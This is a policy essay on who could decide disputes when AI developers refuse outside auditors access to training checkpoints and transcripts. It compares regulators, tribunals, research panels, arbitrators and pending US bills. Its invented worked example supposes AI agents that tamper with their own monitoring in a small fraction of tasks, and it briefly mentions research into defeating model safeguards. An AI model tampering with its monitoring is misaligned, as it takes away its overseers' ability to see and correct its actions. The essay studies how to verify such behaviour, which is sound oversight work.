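The AI Act gives researchers no way to get a ruling when a developer refuses their request. Several kinds of institution could fill that gap. A regulator, a specialist tribunal, or a neutral working under a court could decide access disputes and force developers to comply. An independent panel could vet researchers' requests, and an arbitrator named in an access contract could settle disputes between the parties. The law could also give accredited auditors a right to see what they need. This would leave fewer disputes to settle, but auditors could not arbitrate those that remain because they would be a party to them.

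| Design | Who appoints and pays | Who may apply | Power over a refusal | How it handles secrets | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Government appoints; taxpayers or industry fees pay | Often nobody, because the regulator picks its own cases | Can order disclosure and seek penalties | Staff read the files under a legal duty of secrecy | Too few experts, or experts too close to the industry |
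| Tribunal or court-supervised neutral | Government or a judge appoints; taxpayers or the parties pay | Anyone with a legal right to the material | Binding order, subject to appeal | Private hearings and protective orders | Delay |
| Research panel | A university or charity appoints; developers pay into a fund | Researchers with a written proposal | Binding for material that developers agree to list | Researchers work in a secure environment | Developers list little, or leave |
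| Contract arbitrator | Both sides choose and pay | Only the two parties | Binding, but limited to what the contract promises | Private hearing under confidentiality terms | Developers reject the clause or promise less |
| Accredited auditor | Government or a professional body accredits; the developer usually hires and pays | The auditor itself | A legal right, which someone else has to enforce | The developer sets security rules for the visit | Auditors who need the client ask for less |

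### An invented request

Suppose a developer announces that its agents tamper with their monitoring in fewer than one in 300 tasks, and that nothing in their training made them more likely to do it. An auditor with a contract for 60 working days asks for ten training checkpoints and 1,000 transcripts of agents working inside the company. The developer offers summaries of both instead, citing trade secrets and the privacy of employees whose messages appear in the transcripts.

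An arbiter could first choose the least exposing form of access that can answer the researcher's question, then ask whether the remaining expected harm outweighs the value of the answer.

In the first step, if the auditor reads 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts and finds no tampering, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. It would need about 900 clean transcripts to support the developer's figure, so 1,000 is a reasonable number to ask for. A hundred clean transcripts would rule out only rates above about 3%. These estimates assume that the auditor recognises tampering when it sees it and that the developer does not pick the sample.

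The auditor can't answer the question from summaries, even if it can spot-check them. If it compared 100 summaries with the originals and found no omissions, up to 3% of the other summaries could still leave out an incident, which is nine times the rate in dispute. The auditor therefore needs the originals, but it can read them in a supervised room with the employees' names removed.

The auditor has to run its own tests on the checkpoints to find out whether tampering became more common during training. It can query the checkpoints on the developer's servers, so it doesn't need copies of the weights.

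The second step needs estimates of harm and value. All the figures below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Option | Can it answer the question? | Chance of a leak | Damage from a leak | Cost of staff time | Total expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's summaries | No | Near zero | Small | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Transcripts in a supervised room, checkpoints on the developer's servers | Yes | 0.5% | $40 million | $300,000 | $500,000 |
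| Copies of everything sent to the auditor | Yes | 2% | $2 billion | $100,000 | $40.1 million |

Suppose also that the audit has a 2% chance of uncovering a serious fault that the developer missed, that the developer would fix it in time in half of those cases, and that each fix would prevent $100 million of harm. The answer is then worth $1 million, twice the expected harm of the supervised arrangement, so the decider should order that arrangement. Sending copies would cost 40 times what the answer is worth.

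A real arbiter would have only rough ranges, and some people will dislike putting a number on privacy. But the figures show what the two sides need to argue about. Under these assumptions, the developer can defeat the supervised arrangement only if the chance of a leak is above 1.75%. It would have to explain how a leak could be that likely from a locked room and its own servers.

### A regulator that can compel

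The FTC, which subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, can already compel developers to hand over documents. A company can ask the commission to narrow a demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal judge to enforce the demand, and judges usually agree if it is reasonably specific and relevant to something the agency may investigate. In the invented case, the FTC could investigate whether the developer's claim about tampering deceived its customers, and demand the transcripts as evidence.

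An FTC investigation would help the auditor only indirectly. The FTC investigates on its own behalf, generally keeps what it collects confidential, and has no procedure for ruling on an auditor's request. It often makes a company hire an outside assessor as part of a settlement, but by then the investigation is over.

Two proposals in Congress would create a stronger regulator in the Commerce Department. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). This would give the regulator the FDA's main advantage, because a developer that withheld important evidence would risk not getting approval. Independent verification organisations would do the testing.

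The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before their release or internal use. Its sponsors published their plan on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), and a discussion draft followed in early December. An evaluator already inside the company might get the 1,000 transcripts without a formal dispute, but a private auditor would still need someone to rule on its request. According to Hashim and colleagues, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

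OpenAI proposed a much weaker regulator in a blueprint for federal law on June 2, 2026. Khan (2026) reviews the blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but could not block a model, and if CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan likens this to "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement." A red team tries to make a system fail.

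OpenAI's blueprint also lets developers redact their public safety reports to protect security, trade secrets and "proprietary information", which could cover almost anything. Khan recommends that developers file a full copy confidentially with a regulator and that the law name an adjudicator for contested redactions, but the blueprint includes neither measure. Anthropic's framework, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the release of models that fail their tests.

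A regulator needs expert staff to make good decisions. An earlier House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, and Khan expects the main difficulty to be hiring experts whom the developers also want. Many of these experts will have worked at the companies they judge, so the regulator will need rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods between jobs. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, raises a similar worry about a third bill. In the invented case, an agency that couldn't estimate the chance of a leak itself would probably use the developer's estimate.

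### A tribunal, or a neutral under a court

A tribunal could treat the auditor and the developer as equal parties because it would not be running its own investigation. Its members might be a judge, a security engineer and a researcher who has evaluated models. Congress would first have to give auditors or researchers a legal right to the material, because otherwise the tribunal would have no right to enforce. A court can already appoint a special master to do the same work, but only in a lawsuit.

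The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most advanced AI, contains a useful template for an appeal. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the developer could ask for an expedited hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to the federal district court in Washington and the appeals court above it. Violating the order could cost up to $10 million a day.

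An access tribunal could copy the bill's fast hearing and require anyone who wants to withhold a file to justify the refusal. The bill's hearing would not itself help an auditor, because it exists to protect developers from the government.

In the invented case, the tribunal could let one expert from each side read a few dozen transcripts in private and report on whether removing the names protects the employees. It would probably order the supervised arrangement. The developer might then appeal, and if the order did not take effect during the appeal, the audit would end before the case did. The tribunal could avoid this by letting the auditor start on the transcripts that neither side considers sensitive.

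A permanent tribunal might also have little to do. Khan counts roughly five leading developers in the United States, and they might be involved in only a few disputes a year. Members who rarely heard a case would soon fall behind the technology. Part-time members chosen from a list of people who still work in the field would cost less and probably be better informed, though the tribunal would have to check each one for ties to the developer in the dispute.

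### A panel for researchers

University researchers usually have no contract with a developer, so they have nothing to arbitrate. A panel could judge their proposals instead, as the YODA Project does for clinical trial data. Researchers proposed something similar for AI in a 2024 paper on safe harbors, which are promises not to punish good-faith research. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) summarises the paper and describes how companies responded.

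The paper examined the policies of seven developers and found that none fully protected outside research. It proposed a legal safe harbor, in which companies would promise not to sue researchers who follow accepted rules for reporting faults, and a technical one, in which they would promise not to suspend or slow down those researchers' accounts. The technical promise requires someone to distinguish researchers from attackers, since both may send the same forbidden prompts. Klyman and colleagues suggest that credible outsiders could help by reviewing applications in advance or suspensions afterwards. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbor.

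OpenAI responded to an early draft of the paper by extending its legal protection to "model issues research" and, in limited cases, to academic work on model safety. After the paper came out, Anthropic began paying researchers who found new ways to defeat its models' safeguards across many dangerous requests. These were improvements, but the companies still controlled who got access. Klyman and colleagues reported in February 2025 that companies generally chose who took part in their research programmes. Meta, which protected only security research, reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

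The companies' response suggests that a voluntary panel would start with modest material. In the invented case, the developer might list old transcripts from a released model but not the checkpoints. The panel could then approve the auditor's proposal but give the auditor only half of what it needed.

Developers would find it harder to keep the list short if public funding or government contracts required a minimum list. The panel would also need a security specialist to judge the risk of misuse.

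### An arbitrator named in the contract

Arbitration needs no new law, because the developer and the auditor can agree in advance that a named person will settle disputes and that the decision will bind them. US courts normally enforce such decisions. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, they can set one aside only on narrow grounds, such as corruption, evident bias, or a ruling beyond the powers the contract gave the arbitrator.

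An arbitrator who knows the contract and has already signed a confidentiality agreement could rule in days, which would have suited the dispute between Apollo and OpenAI.

The wording of the contract would largely decide the invented case. If it promises "relevant checkpoints and monitoring records", the arbitrator can find that a summary is not a record and use the two-step rule to set the viewing conditions. If it promises "sufficient information, in a form chosen by the developer", the auditor will probably lose, even though it cannot answer its question from the summaries. A developer that expects disputes will therefore prefer the second wording. The auditor can at least see the wording before it signs, and can decline the contract or publish the clause.

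A developer with several evaluators may appear before the same arbitrator repeatedly, which gives the arbitrator a reason to favor it. An outside body could reduce this pressure by choosing the arbitrator from a list. It could also publish summaries of decisions, with secrets removed, so that later evaluators would know how arbitrators had interpreted similar clauses.

### Auditors with a right of access

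Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can vouch mostly for a particular system. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all leading models. Level 2 covers the whole company, uses more non-public information, and relies less on the company's word. They want the most advanced developers to reach it soon. At level 4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

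The levels let an arbiter penalize a developer without forcing it to give more access. In the invented case, the arbiter could let the developer provide only summaries but bar it from claiming level 2 for the audit. This would matter if insurers or government buyers required level 2, but otherwise the developer might readily accept the lower level.

Among current proposals, the July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed access clauses, though Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. Under the July text, a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would hire a third party every year to check whether it was following its own safety framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also hire an independent verification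 organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework was good enough.

The yearly auditor and the verification organisation would both have a right to timely access to the records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for their work. The developer could make the auditor read documents on the developer's premises and forbid notes and copies. Its security rules for the verification organisation would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

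Under these clauses, the developer in the invented case could insist on a supervised room, but it could not provide summaries instead of records the reviewer reasonably needed. Neither clause mentions the privacy of users or employees. The verification organisation would be entitled to unredacted material, so it could object to the removal of employees' names. This could be fixed by adding a sentence that allows developers to remove names the reviewer does not need.

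The access clauses also don't specify who decides what is "reasonably necessary". If the developer told the yearly auditor that 100 transcripts were enough, the attorney general could sue for an injunction and up to $1 million for each day of the violation, as could a state attorney general who had opted in to receive the developers' incident reports. A judge would then decide, but the auditor would first have to persuade one of them to sue over the other 900 transcripts. A verification organisation would have to describe any important limit on its access in its report, which would go to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time.

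The bill handles redactions in the developer's public documents better than OpenAI's blueprint does. The developer would have to explain each redaction, keep the hidden text for five years and send the Commerce Department a full copy, which would provide the confidential copy Khan recommends. The department could set standards for the explanations, but the redaction clause doesn't give an auditor a way to contest a redaction.

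Under the licensing rules, a verification organisation would lose its licence if the models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An organisation that accepted summaries that lacked detail would therefore risk its whole business. This would help counter the kind of pressure METR felt to stay on good terms with developers.

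That pressure would remain because the developer would still choose and pay its reviewer. The bill forbids financial interests between the two sides and payment that depends on the results. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, another commentary on LessWrong, the bill also requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether the auditors are still independent. Brundage and colleagues would go further, with waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and standard contract terms to stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors. They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

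Khan questions whether private auditors are the right choice. Governments usually rely on them when there are too many companies to inspect directly, but there are only about five leading developers. Government assessors would not depend on a developer for their fees and could more easily use classified information. This is a good argument for government inspection, but outsiders are still needed because a government may have its own reasons to keep a finding secret.

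Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with lighter requirements. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists. This deadline is of little use without a strong right of access, because an evaluator could report a risk only if it had seen enough to recognise it.

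Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given leading AI developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors. Developers may therefore have to hire them before Congress votes on any of these proposals. The contracts they sign this month will determine who settles the first disputes.

### Deadlines, proof and silence

The auditor in the hypothetical case has 60 working days. Suppose it makes its request on day 10 and needs 25 days to read the transcripts and test the checkpoints. It must start work by the end of day 35, which leaves 25 days for the ruling and for preparing the files. If preparing the files takes five days, the decider has 20 days to rule.

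If, again for illustration, a named arbitrator needs 10 working days, a regulator 20, a tribunal 30 and a research panel 40, only the arbitrator and the regulator would rule in time, unless the tribunal and the panel could extend the audit. The EU's 33-week timetable for platform data is several times longer than the audit. An accredited auditor could start at once, but would also have to wait for a ruling from one of the other bodies if the developer disputed what was necessary.

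Delay can also change the arbiter's decision. Suppose the developer releases the model on day 50, and a fault found after that would already have done much of its damage. The value of the audit might fall from $1 million to $400,000, while the supervised arrangement would still carry $500,000 in expected harm. A request that deserved to succeed in week four would then fail in week twelve, even though the developer had produced no new evidence. The arbiter should therefore value the audit as of the day the auditor asked, at least when the developer caused the delay.

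The burden of proof matters when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the experts can only estimate that the chance of a leak from the supervised arrangement is between 0.5% and 3%. At 3%, the expected harm is $1.5 million, which exceeds the value of the answer. If the developer has to prove that the harm is greater than the value, it can't, and the auditor gets access. If the auditor has to prove the opposite, it can't do so either, and it doesn't get access.

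The developer should probably bear the burden of proof for the transcripts and the remote tests, because it controls the room and the servers and can best show how they might leak. If the auditor requests copies of the weights, it should have to prove its case, because a mistake would be permanent and the auditor knows best how well it can protect them.

The rules also have to cover what happens when the arbiter misses its deadline. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model if the evaluation was late. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead, because automatic permission makes the check weakest when the agency is busiest. Access disputes raise the same problem. Treating a missed deadline as a refusal would benefit developers when the arbiter is understaffed, while treating it as permission could let researchers open dangerous files before anyone had considered the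 risk.

For the invented request, the default could depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If nobody ruled by day 30, the auditor could start reading the transcripts in the supervised room, where it cannot make copies. The auditor would have no access to the checkpoints until a substitute decider ruled. In the meantime, the developer could not cite the audit to support the model's release, which would give it a reason to want a quick ruling.

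### The developers' case against an outside decider

Developers can reasonably object that an arbiter suffers little from its own mistakes. If it underestimates the danger and a thief gets the weights, the developer loses its most valuable asset and the public faces an unprotected model, while the arbiter loses at most a part-time job. This is the best argument for limiting what an arbiter can decide. A rule that no arbiter may order a developer to send out copies of the weights would hinder auditors little, since they can run most of their tests on the developer's servers. But if a developer wrongly refuses an auditor and the model later harms people, much of the damage will likewise fall on others.

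Developers also doubt that outsiders understand the technology well enough. OpenAI has made this argument about the US government, although its blueprint would give CAISI a mandatory role once the agency had the skills and staff. The worry is justified for a generalist judge or a new agency. It's less convincing for simpler questions, such as whether a summary can support a claim about one task in 300, which any competent statistician can answer. The arbiter can hire an expert for the harder ones.

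Another objection is that every arbiter adds someone who could leak confidential files. An arbiter that handled disputes for all the leading developers would also attract spies. It could reduce the risk by opening the files only when it could not rule without them. In the invented case, it might need to read at most a handful of transcripts, and it could read those at the developer's office.

An access arbiter would decide only who could examine a model, not whether it could be released, and its orders would usually increase the number of independent examiners. It would therefore differ from a gatekeeper that controls releases. OpenAI's blueprint warns against relying on "a single institutional gatekeeper" and would leave companies free to share models with several kinds of tester. Khan agrees that it is legitimate to want to avoid a lone government censor between a company and its customers.

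The hardest objection to answer is that developers will stop inviting outsiders. The hypothetical developer didn't have to publish its figure of one in 300, and might not have if an auditor could then demand 1,000 transcripts to check it. Vague claims are harder to audit than precise ones, so a strong arbiter could make companies less informative. A law could prevent this by specifying which claims developers must make and have audited. Without such a law, an arbiter should limit its orders to what the developer has chosen to claim or promised to show, and the developer should have to drop any claim it won't let anyone test.
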